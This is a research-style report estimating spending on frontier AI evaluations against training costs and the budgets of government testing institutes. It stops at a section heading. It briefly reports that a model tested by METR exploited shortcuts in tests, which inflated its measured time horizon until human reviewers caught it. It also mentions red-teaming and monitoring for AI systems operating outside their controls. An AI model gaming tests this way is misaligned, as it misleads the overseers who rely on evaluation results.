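# Spending on AI Evaluation Compared with Training Budgets and Testing Capacity

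## What is being compared, and what counts as evaluation spending

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before such a model reaches the public, and often afterwards, specialists test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it acts against its users' instructions, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get round them. A planned test of this kind is called an evaluation. Many people who follow AI think that far too little is spent on evaluations compared with what is spent on building the models. Checking this means estimating the two amounts and dividing one by the other, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to count in each.

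Three kinds of organization run evaluations. Developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the testing themselves. They publish system cards with their models to report tests and results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. That figure is a share of evaluations, not of money, and covers only what developers disclosed. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of developers, an internal team usually assesses first what a model can do and then the protections around it, and outsiders may support either stage.

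Governments have testing institutes too. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff design and run their own evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks. The American centre also began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and changed its name again in 2026, when its abbreviation became CAISSI. This report calls it CAISI throughout. Some evaluators are independent of both governments and developers, such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

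### What an evaluation involves

In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, distinguished between tasks, benchmarks and evaluations. A task is one problem for the model to solve. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks meant for repeated use. An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions, the grading and the report. Counting only the cost of running a benchmark therefore misses much of the cost of an evaluation.

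Evaluation starts with deciding what to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, define the capability precisely, and then look for existing benchmarks that fit. The Network, which links nine countries and the European Union, also warns evaluators of frontier models to watch for benchmarks on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them.

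When no suitable test exists, building one can be expensive for reasons that have little to do with computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. The new tasks would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said he would have to buy knowledge of such flaws on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

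The evaluator then needs a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and control software that lets a model work through a task over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in a harness that keeps track of its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish the same task in a simpler one. Results also depend on the amount of computing. In one AISI cybersecurity evaluation, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. The cost of finding out what a model can do therefore depends on how much effort evaluators choose to put in. They then make many runs, each of which is one attempt by a model at one task.

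Grading comes next, and software often does it. The grader may itself be a language model, in which case the Network wants evaluators to check its scores against human judgements on a sample. People also have to read what the model did. OpenAI's playbook cites METR's tests of GPT-5.4, which at first pointed to a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. This review is slow, skilled work, and with a budget for computing alone, the evaluators would have reported a time horizon about twice as long as the corrected estimate.

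The report should give the harness, budget and checks along with the score, since a reader cannot interpret the score without them.

Some outside testing is much lighter than this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two other arrangements, expert probing and methodology review. In expert probing, specialists try a model on work from their own field and fill in structured surveys. OpenAI used methodology review for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, it trained versions for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat that, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead. Outside spending on the review was presumably much smaller than the cost of the experiments, which is one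 reason to be careful about using spending to measure scrutiny.

### Four versions of the claim

People who call evaluation underfunded are often making different claims, and the evidence for one may do little for another.

The most common comparison is between spending on training and spending on evaluation. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, contrasted the billions going to training with the "thousands of dollars" going to independent benchmarking. *The Billion Dollar Blind Spot*, a gentic.news page that discusses his remark, puts the budgets of independent evaluation organisations in the low millions, so by its account his figure is too low if taken literally. His contrast also covers only independent benchmarking, so it leaves out what developers spend on testing their own models.

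"Training" is also ambiguous. It can mean the final training run, which produces the released model, or it can mean R&D compute. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to create models, including experiments, synthetic data and final runs, but not the computing that serves customers, so it is larger by definition. An evaluation share (evaluation spending divided by development spending) is therefore meaningful only if the measure of development spending is named and both amounts cover the same period.

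A second version of the comparison counts people. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) finds a "disturbing imbalance" in how AI companies staff their work and suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson counts safety-oriented roles in general, so the figure cannot be used as the number of evaluators. It would include someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but never runs an evaluation.

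Other critics compare an institute's budget with its duties. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI and concludes that the centre is "not resourced to execute" them as well as the country needs. On this argument, whether CAISI has enough money depends on its tasks, not on how much developers spend on training models. Some officials take a similar view. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports on a July 2026 hearing at which Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, said it would need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, agreed that it could use more resources but didn't name a figure.

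Another complaint is that evaluators cannot do enough testing before each release. This concerns testing capacity, the amount of testing of a given quality that an evaluator can finish in the time available. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with unreleased models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers may also share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Apollo Research (2024) had already described the coverage of evaluations as "typically low".

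Money would help with some of this, but perhaps not with the part that testers mind most. An evaluator with ten times the budget might still get four days for testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from developers giving access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

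### What goes into the count

Most of the disagreement about what counts as evaluation spending is between a narrow definition and a broad one. The narrow definition covers designing, running and reporting tests on frontier models, and the broad one adds safeguard research, standards work and monitoring.

| Activity | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks and benchmarks, including human baselines | Yes | Yes |
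| Running tests, grading, reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes |
| Human uplift studies and expert probing | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks and graders that also serve training | Testing share only | Testing share only |
| Monitoring after release | Repeat tests only | Yes |
| Standards work | No | Yes |
| Research on safeguards | No | Yes |
| Other safety research | No | No |

Building benchmarks clearly counts as evaluation spending, but the spending can be uneven from year to year. According to IFP, a suite of tests can last for years before it needs major changes, so spending may be concentrated at the start. The simplest treatment is to count the full cost in the year the money is spent, as the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to measuring research spending, does for equipment. One year's figure can then look high or low simply because an institute has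 just finished building something. Test design also includes research on how to measure models better and the software for running tests.

Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The narrow count includes it because it is a form of testing. Repairing the weaknesses is safeguard work, which only the broad count includes. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with, say, an internet search alone. The narrow count includes these studies and the payments to their participants.

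Available budgets for standards and monitoring often combine work that belongs in the narrow count with work that belongs only in the broad count. IFP's proposed budget for CAISI has one line for developing "AI evaluations and standards" and another for monitoring the AI landscape and running evaluations. Together they make up $38.3 million of the $52 million in its four main workstreams, and each mixes both kinds of work. The standards line, for instance, covers guidance on secure government data centres as well as tests for weapons-related capabilities. The whole of a mixed line can go into the broad count, but any narrow figure taken from it is an estimate and needs to be labelled as one. Within monitoring, repeating a planned test on a model six months after release is still evaluation, but gathering incident reports or studying how foreign companies use AI is not.

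"Safety research" is the loosest of these categories. The broad count includes research on safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and blocking systems around a model. It excludes research on how to train models to have better aims and on how models work internally, unless that research produces a test. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Including the excluded research would raise developers' totals most, because they do much of it, and would change the question to one about safety spending as a whole.

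Audits also span both counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026) addresses whether outsiders can verify developers' safety and security claims, and whether developers' practices meet relevant standards. Tests that auditors run belong in the narrow count, but reviews of a company's practices are closer to standards work and belong in the broad count.

The hardest cost to classify is probably that of tasks and graders used for both training and evaluation. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and they can use the same tasks and graders to evaluate models. The OECD's rule for laboratories and computers that support research alongside other work is to divide the cost, for example by staff numbers or time, where neither use predominates. For graders, the natural measure is the share of runs. If a developer spends $10 million on a set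 of tasks and graders, and 40% of the runs are planned tests, then $4 million is evaluation spending and $6 million is development. If nearly all the runs were for training, the whole cost would go to development. Outsiders will seldom know the split, and when they don't, they should leave the item out of the total and note that it is missing.

Management, rent and security count toward evaluation spending in proportion to the work they support. Security is a significant concern for an evaluator that handles unreleased models. After two incidents in 2026, described below, METR hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer (METR, 2026), and those salaries are part of the cost of testing.

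### Counting each dollar once

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors by paying them directly, covering the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline. This arrangement makes it easy to count the same resources twice.

Adding up what developers and evaluators each report can count the same spending twice. In an invented example, a developer spends $20 million on its own testing, pays an independent evaluator $2 million, and gives it model access worth $3 million at list price. The evaluator spends $5 million in cash over the year, including the developer's $2 million. The correct total is $25 million in cash ($20 million plus $5 million), with the $3 million of donated computing listed separately. If the access is included in both organizations' figures, the developer might report $25 million and the evaluator $8 million. Adding those gives $33 million, which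 counts both the payment and the free access twice.

Each pound or dollar is counted once, under the organisation that finally spends it on testing, and donated computing is listed separately. If an evaluator buys computing or rents an office, the payment counts as the evaluator's spending and is not counted again for the seller or landlord.

Statisticians who measure research spending do much the same. Under the OECD manual, when one organisation buys a research project from another, the one that does the work reports the cost and the buyer leaves it out of its own total. However, the buyer does report the cost of contractors who work under its management on its own projects. By analogy, OpenAI would report the fees of biologists who score a model in an exercise that it designed and ran, while an outside laboratory that applied its own methods would report its own costs.

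Government budgets often follow a different convention and count money by funder. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) gives the example of a public institute with a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million pays for contract research financed by outsiders. Counting by funder attributes 7 million to the government and 3 million to the outsiders, while counting by final spender attributes all 10 million to the institute. Either method avoids double counting if everyone uses it, but mixing them can count the 3 million twice or omit it. The OECD also notes that counting by spender has the drawback that the figures take longer to appear than budgets do.

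Grants can also be counted twice. METR lists AISI among its funders and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Adding AISI's whole budget to METR's spending would count AISI's grant twice, so the grant has to be subtracted from AISI's figure. Foundation grants likewise count only when the recipients spend them, and the foundations' own costs of raising and distributing money do not count.

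METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, has written that several developers provide this access for research even when METR is not conducting a specific evaluation. The OECD manual would allow the main total to include an estimate of this access's market value. It is better to keep that estimate separate here because the list price is not what the access costs the developer to provide, some of the use falls outside any particular evaluation, and the value of the credits does not measure how much testing they supported.

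An incident at METR in March 2026 illustrates the last of these. An attacker stole a key to one developer's public models and used it for three weeks, consuming donated credits worth about $600,000 at list price. None of that computing was used for evaluations. METR had received the credits free, so there was no bill to limit their use, and its staff were so used to heavy traffic from large evaluations that they did not notice at first.

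## Estimating what it costs to train a frontier model

An evaluation share is evaluation spending divided by development spending, which can reasonably be measured in three ways. The smallest measure is the cost of the final training run. It is useful for questions about one release, such as how much an institute spent testing a model compared with the cost of the computing used to train it, but it works poorly for annual budgets because an institute may test several models in a year and a developer may go months without a final run.

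A year of R&D compute is a better match for annual budgets because it also covers experiments and unreleased models. This measure shows how a company divides its computing between building and testing models, although the R&D total will include some of the testing.

Total development spending includes R&D compute, the pay of researchers and engineers, and other research costs. It is the fairest comparison for evaluation budgets, which also include salaries, but it is the hardest to estimate. The choice of denominator can make a large difference to the evaluation share. If a developer spends $4 billion on R&D compute, $2 billion on research staff and $60 million on evaluation, including the evaluators' pay, then evaluation equals 1.5% of its R&D compute spending but 1% of its total development spending.

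Investment in data centres gives the largest figures, but it is a poor denominator because most of the hardware serves other users and purposes. Capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing and money goes into AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Google and Meta own large fleets of chips, but they divide them between their frontier laboratories, cloud customers and other AI products. Outsiders can't see the split, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives only a wide range for Google DeepMind's computing in late 2025, equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip).

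Data-centre spending is also hard to compare with one year's evaluation budget, because the up-front money buys equipment that lasts for years. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Future commitments are even less suitable for the comparison. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that only about half of the cost will arise by the end of 2030. Dividing one year's evaluation budget by that total would produce a tiny share however much testing the company did.

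### Pricing the hardware, the power and the people

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough public method for estimating the cost of a training run. The method starts with the purchase price of the hardware, which includes the AI chips, the servers that hold them, and about 23% more for the network that connects the servers into a cluster. Because the developer can reuse the hardware afterward, the estimate includes only the value that the hardware loses during the run.

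To work out that loss, they assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips offer more computing per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip keeps 10^−0.14 of its value after one year, or about 72%. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately:

value per chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

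A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and there are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. It is slightly higher than the 28% of its value that a chip actually loses in a year because the formula uses a straight-line decline, which makes little difference for a run of a few months. For example, a hypothetical chip worth $40,000 at the start of the run, including its share of the server and network, costs about $1.47 per hour of use. If the developer had bought it for $40,000 one year before the run, it would have been worth about $29,000 at the start, and each hour would cost about $1.07.

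Cottier and colleagues calculate the cost of energy separately, multiplying the price of electricity by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws on average, an allowance for cooling and other data-centre overheads, and the number of chip-hours. With electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rating of one kilowatt, an average draw of 75% and overheads of 20%, energy costs about 7 cents per chip-hour. This is small compared with the cost of hardware, which fits their finding that energy made up only 2–6% of the development cost of the four models they studied most closely.

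A simpler approach is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. The results were about twice as high on average. Large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so public rental prices tend to exceed what they pay. But outsiders can look up rental prices, whereas they rarely know when a developer bought its chips or for how much.

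Estimates of GPT-4's training cost differ widely depending on what they count. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware use and energy for the final training run cost $40 million, while buying the hardware cost $800 million. The $800 million is relevant to a company considering whether it could afford to compete. Only the $40 million belongs in a calculation of evaluation spending as a share of training cost, because the chips were later used for other work.

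Staff costs are harder to estimate because developers seldom disclose who worked on a model or for how long. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed on a model's paper, estimated how much of their time they spent on it, and multiplied by their pay and the length of the project. Their median values were 20% of a contributor's time and $330,000 a year in pay, including equity, taxes and benefits. By that method, 500 contributors over one year would cost $33 million. The 20% figure is uncertain because their range for most of the models was 5% to 80%. They estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of total development cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, or 19–33% without equity. A training budget that excludes staff may therefore omit almost half of the total.

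Cottier and colleagues are best known for estimating that the cost of final training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They based this on 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. If the trend continued from GPT-4, a run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Their data stop at the end of 2023, and there are now reasons to doubt that the cost of a typical frontier model has kept growing at that rate. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, in a correction that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

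### What 10^26 FLOP costs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the count covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage.

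Outside estimators have started to revise their numbers. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models started with about 3×10^26 FLOP of training, wrote in the same discussion that they might have needed the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of the 50,000 he had assumed. He also pointed out that, because of the word "most", Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier speculated that Mythos used around 10^27 FLOP, as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That is still possible, though Kaplan's remark about public estimates counts against it.

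These revisions affect the evaluation share because training cost is proportional to FLOP if price and efficiency stay the same. If the estimate for a model is revised from 3×10^26 FLOP to 10^26, the estimated cost of its final run falls to a third, and the same testing budget becomes three times as large a share of that cost.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million if each chip completes 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Dividing 10^26 by 4×10^14 gives 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

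Other values are plausible for both assumptions. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second in the number format most often used for training, so 4×10^14 means a utilisation of about 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used lower utilisations of 15–35% for the main stages of training, and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00. They were pricing runs on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections, so the lower utilisations may be too pessimistic for an American developer. The table applies their prices to 10^26 FLOP, with costs rounded to the nearest $5 million.

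| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2.00 an hour | At $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $375 million | $560 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $170 million | $225 million | $335 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 40% | 69 million | $105 million | $140 million | $210 million |

So the estimate could range from about $100 million to more than $550 million, even with the FLOP count fixed. Prices could also be higher than those in the table. Anthropic's computing costs for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, as TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reported from the company's filing. At $4 an hour, the 69 million chip-hours would cost about $280 million.

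Reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model's good attempts at tasks, could raise the cost more than any plausible change in the price of a chip-hour. Generating the attempts uses chips much less efficiently than the first stage of training does. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the right value is unsettled. If 30% of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the first stage would take 49 million chip-hours and reinforcement learning 84 million. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $265 million, nearly double the simple estimate. If reinforcement learning ran at 5% utilisation instead, the run would cost about $435 million.

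Less precise number formats lower the cost of training because chips work faster with them. Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 1.5 times as high for a model trained in the eight-bit format FP8, which would make each operation about a third cheaper at the same utilisation. An estimate that gives a FLOP count without the number format therefore omits a factor that affects the price.

A reasonable starting estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP is $140 million, though that is probably too low for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. On the same assumptions, a run of 3×10^26 FLOP would cost about $420 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. If Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is anywhere near right, training runs have reached a billion dollars roughly when Cottier and colleagues projected, even though most of Anthropic's models are far cheaper.

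### Most R&D compute goes on other things

Developers do a lot of computing before the final training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly run. It also quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who describes companies "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training recipes work best.

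Denain and Wu estimated what share of R&D compute spending goes to final training runs at three companies. The figure for OpenAI is an earlier Epoch estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, they took R&D compute spending from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
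|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's final training runs therefore cost about $500 million in a year when its R&D compute cost about $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and other work. A hypothetical $10 million of testing would have been 2% of spending on the final runs but 0.2% of spending on R&D compute, so the share depends on which total is used.

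The Chinese companies' total spending comes from their own accounts, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They estimated each model's training FLOP and converted it to dollars with the same kind of calculation as above, drawing prices and utilisations at random 50,000 times to measure the uncertainty. They matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for computing some months before release. MiniMax's result depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval of roughly 6–24%. Z.ai's spending figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware that the company owns or leases itself, so its true R&D total is probably somewhat higher and the share for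 final runs somewhat lower.

All three figures are shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers debug code or wait between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Multiplying a model's training FLOP by ten will therefore probably overestimate its developer's total FLOP.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller gap, with a model's development using 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as its final run. They based this on GPT-3, OPT-175B, the open model BLOOM and Meta's general infrastructure, and counted work towards a single model. Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on R&D compute, including basic research and models it never releases, which may explain much of the difference. Their shares imply that R&D compute costs about 4 to 10 times as much as a company's final runs. The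 only direct estimate for a leading American developer is the tenfold ratio at OpenAI, which covers a single year, two years ago, so extrapolating from it to 2026 is a guess.

### What a developer spends in a year

The best figures for total development spending are for Anthropic. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by the technology news site The Information, puts the company's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion went to R&D compute and $2.7 billion to computing for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, which Epoch could not separate. Total development spending was therefore between $4.1 billion and $7 billion, though the upper figure is certainly too high because it counts sales and administration as development. The figures are also based on the company's projections from December 2025, not audited accounts.

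Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or just under $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing more slowly, at about threefold a year. These rates cover all of a company's computing, so they are not comparable with the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues found for individual final runs.

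The $40 billion figure is easy to misuse because it is one quarter multiplied by four, and that quarter was unusually expensive. Sacra, an investor-research site that relays figures from Anthropic's filing, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year would total about $29 billion.

More importantly, the total includes the cost of serving customers. In 2025, R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending ($4.1 billion of $6.8 billion). The same share for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $11 billion, but R&D's share has probably fallen. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, almost four times what Anthropic had projected for all of 2025, and the company must have handled far more customer use to earn it. If R&D's share were down to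 40%, R&D compute for the nine months would be about $7.5 billion. Either estimate is good enough for a rough comparison if it is labeled as a guess.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, a figure that Epoch's guide to AI chip users also reports. This covers compute of all kinds, while the $5 billion figure from 2024 excludes compute used to serve customers, so the two figures don't show that R&D compute grew tenfold.

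With growth this fast, using figures from different years distorts an evaluation share. If a developer's R&D compute grew fourfold a year, dividing its 2026 evaluation spending by its 2025 R&D compute would make the share look four times its actual size.

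## Adding up the budgets of government testing institutes

Spending by government institutes is easier to estimate than spending by most other evaluators because governments publish the institutes' planned funding. But an announced sum may cover one year or five, and some of it may go to other organisations or never be spent.

### From announcement to spending

In the United States, the president first sends Congress a budget request, which is not binding. Congress may pass an authorisation, a law that sets up a programme and often specifies the most it should receive, but only an appropriation provides money. The agency then plans its spending, and the actual total is known after the year ends. Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law is an authorisation, so CAISI would still need an appropriation if the bill passed.

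In Britain a minister usually announces a sum first, often for several years at once. The department divides it among the years, Parliament votes on the department's totals, and the accounts later show what the department actually spent, called the outturn. Parliament does not vote separately on the budget of AISI, which until 2026 was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, in which the department asked Parliament to approve its revised budget, includes a figure for AISI only as background, with a note that it is not a firm spending commitment.

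The best figure for a past year is the outturn (the amount actually spent), and for the current year it is the appropriation or the department's latest allocation. Requests and new announcements show what an institute may get later, so adding them to current budgets overstates what it has now.

The British financial year runs from April to March and the American one from October to September, so the two countries' budgets for "2026" can cover periods that overlap by only half a year.

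### AISI's budget since 2023

In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million in start-up money for the taskforce that AISI grew out of. This was not an annual budget, so comparing it with the £66 million a year that AISI later received would wrongly suggest that funding had fallen by a third.

DSIT's estimate records no research and development (R&D) spending by AISI in 2024/25, on the grounds that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute was testing models under its old name well before then. The department probably recorded the money under another heading, so the 2024/25 figure should be treated as missing rather than as zero.

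DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26, and AISI still describes its funding as the same amount per financial year. DSIT's later estimate raised the plan to £69.0 million, which is the best figure for the year, though it is still a plan. Actual spending would be in DSIT's accounts, because AISI was a directorate of the department. The £69.0 million is an R&D figure, so it may leave out some administrative costs that DSIT pays from its running-cost budget.

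AISI's planned budget then falls to the £60 million DSIT allocated for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, 9% below the original plan for 2025/26 and 13% below the revised one. A footnote describes this amount as enough "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

DSIT's public announcement, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, lists £240 million for AISI, which is the same £60 million a year over four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported this sum as part of the department's settlement with the Treasury. Anyone adding up press releases could count the £240 million twice and present a lower annual budget as an increase.

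Later figures may be harder to trace. DSIT warned that it might move money between years and programmes, and that its plans would not necessarily match what it actually spent. Computer Weekly reported that the government has since disbanded DSIT and moved its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The new department may present AISI's budget differently.

### The additional £120 million

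On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Budget four days later included the money. "Additional" presumably means on top of the £240 million.

The Treasury's entry for AISI does not state how many years the £120 million covers, so it can't yet be reliably converted to an annual figure. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gives periods for other items, listing £23 million "over three years" for an AI Economics Institute and a further £10 million a year for related work, but these terms can't be assumed to apply to AISI. The table shows how the annual total changes with the period, assuming the £120 million is spread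 evenly on top of £60 million a year.

| Period covered by the £120 million | Extra per year | AISI's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years is a reasonable guess, because AISI's existing allocations end in March 2030 and the current year was more than half over when the Treasury made its announcement. But governments often give new money unevenly, with less in the first year while an institute hires. A new year-by-year allocation for AISI would confirm or correct the guess.

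The same Budget contained several items that could easily be added to AISI's total by mistake. Koopman lists £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Both use AI to defend computer systems, so neither belongs in a count of spending on testing frontier models. There is a stronger case for including the new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That is monitoring after release, so the unit could go into the broad count as a separate item once it starts spending.

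The package also includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Neither sum is counted here because the lab's purpose is not to evaluate the models. But the lab shows why donated computing needs a separate column, since adding the full £200 million in credits to its budget would make the budget look three times its actual size.

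### Removing grants and shared computers from AISI's total

Some of AISI's budget pays for work done outside the institute. The institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund under AISI for outside researchers. AISI also supports the Alignment Project. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister described the project as a "funding consortium" distributing up to £27 million. These three figures should not be added together, because they may overlap and some of the consortium's money probably comes from other funders.

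Like AISI's grant to METR, this money is subtracted from AISI's total and counted under the recipients if it pays for evaluation. Much of the Alignment Project's money would not count at all, because it supports foundational research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them.

The size of the deduction depends on when AISI paid the grants. If it had paid all £15 million in 2025/26, it would have had £54 million of its £69 million left for its own work. If it had spread the payments evenly over three years, it would have paid £5 million that year and had £64 million left.

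Not all of the remainder goes to testing, because AISI also researches safeguards, alignment, and ways to oversee models that may be misaligned. It runs evaluations in most of these areas, but it also looks for solutions, and the published budget does not separate the two. If half of the remainder went to designing, running and reporting tests, the narrow count would be around £30 million. Half is an arbitrary assumption, and the true share could be well above or below it. The full £69 million is therefore best treated as an upper limit on AISI's R&D spending on evaluation that year.

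Computing has to be counted separately from budgets. AISI advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputer programme. That is about 22 times its budget for 2025/26. But the figure covers whole facilities, which other researchers also use, and doesn't measure how many hours AISI uses. Civil Service World lists the expansion of the AI Research Resource separately from AISI's £240 million.

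A better measure would be the chip-hours AISI uses, priced the same way as those in a training run. Their value would be listed beside the cash total, unless AISI paid for them from its own budget, because the cash total would then already include it.

### CAISI's appropriation and its loan

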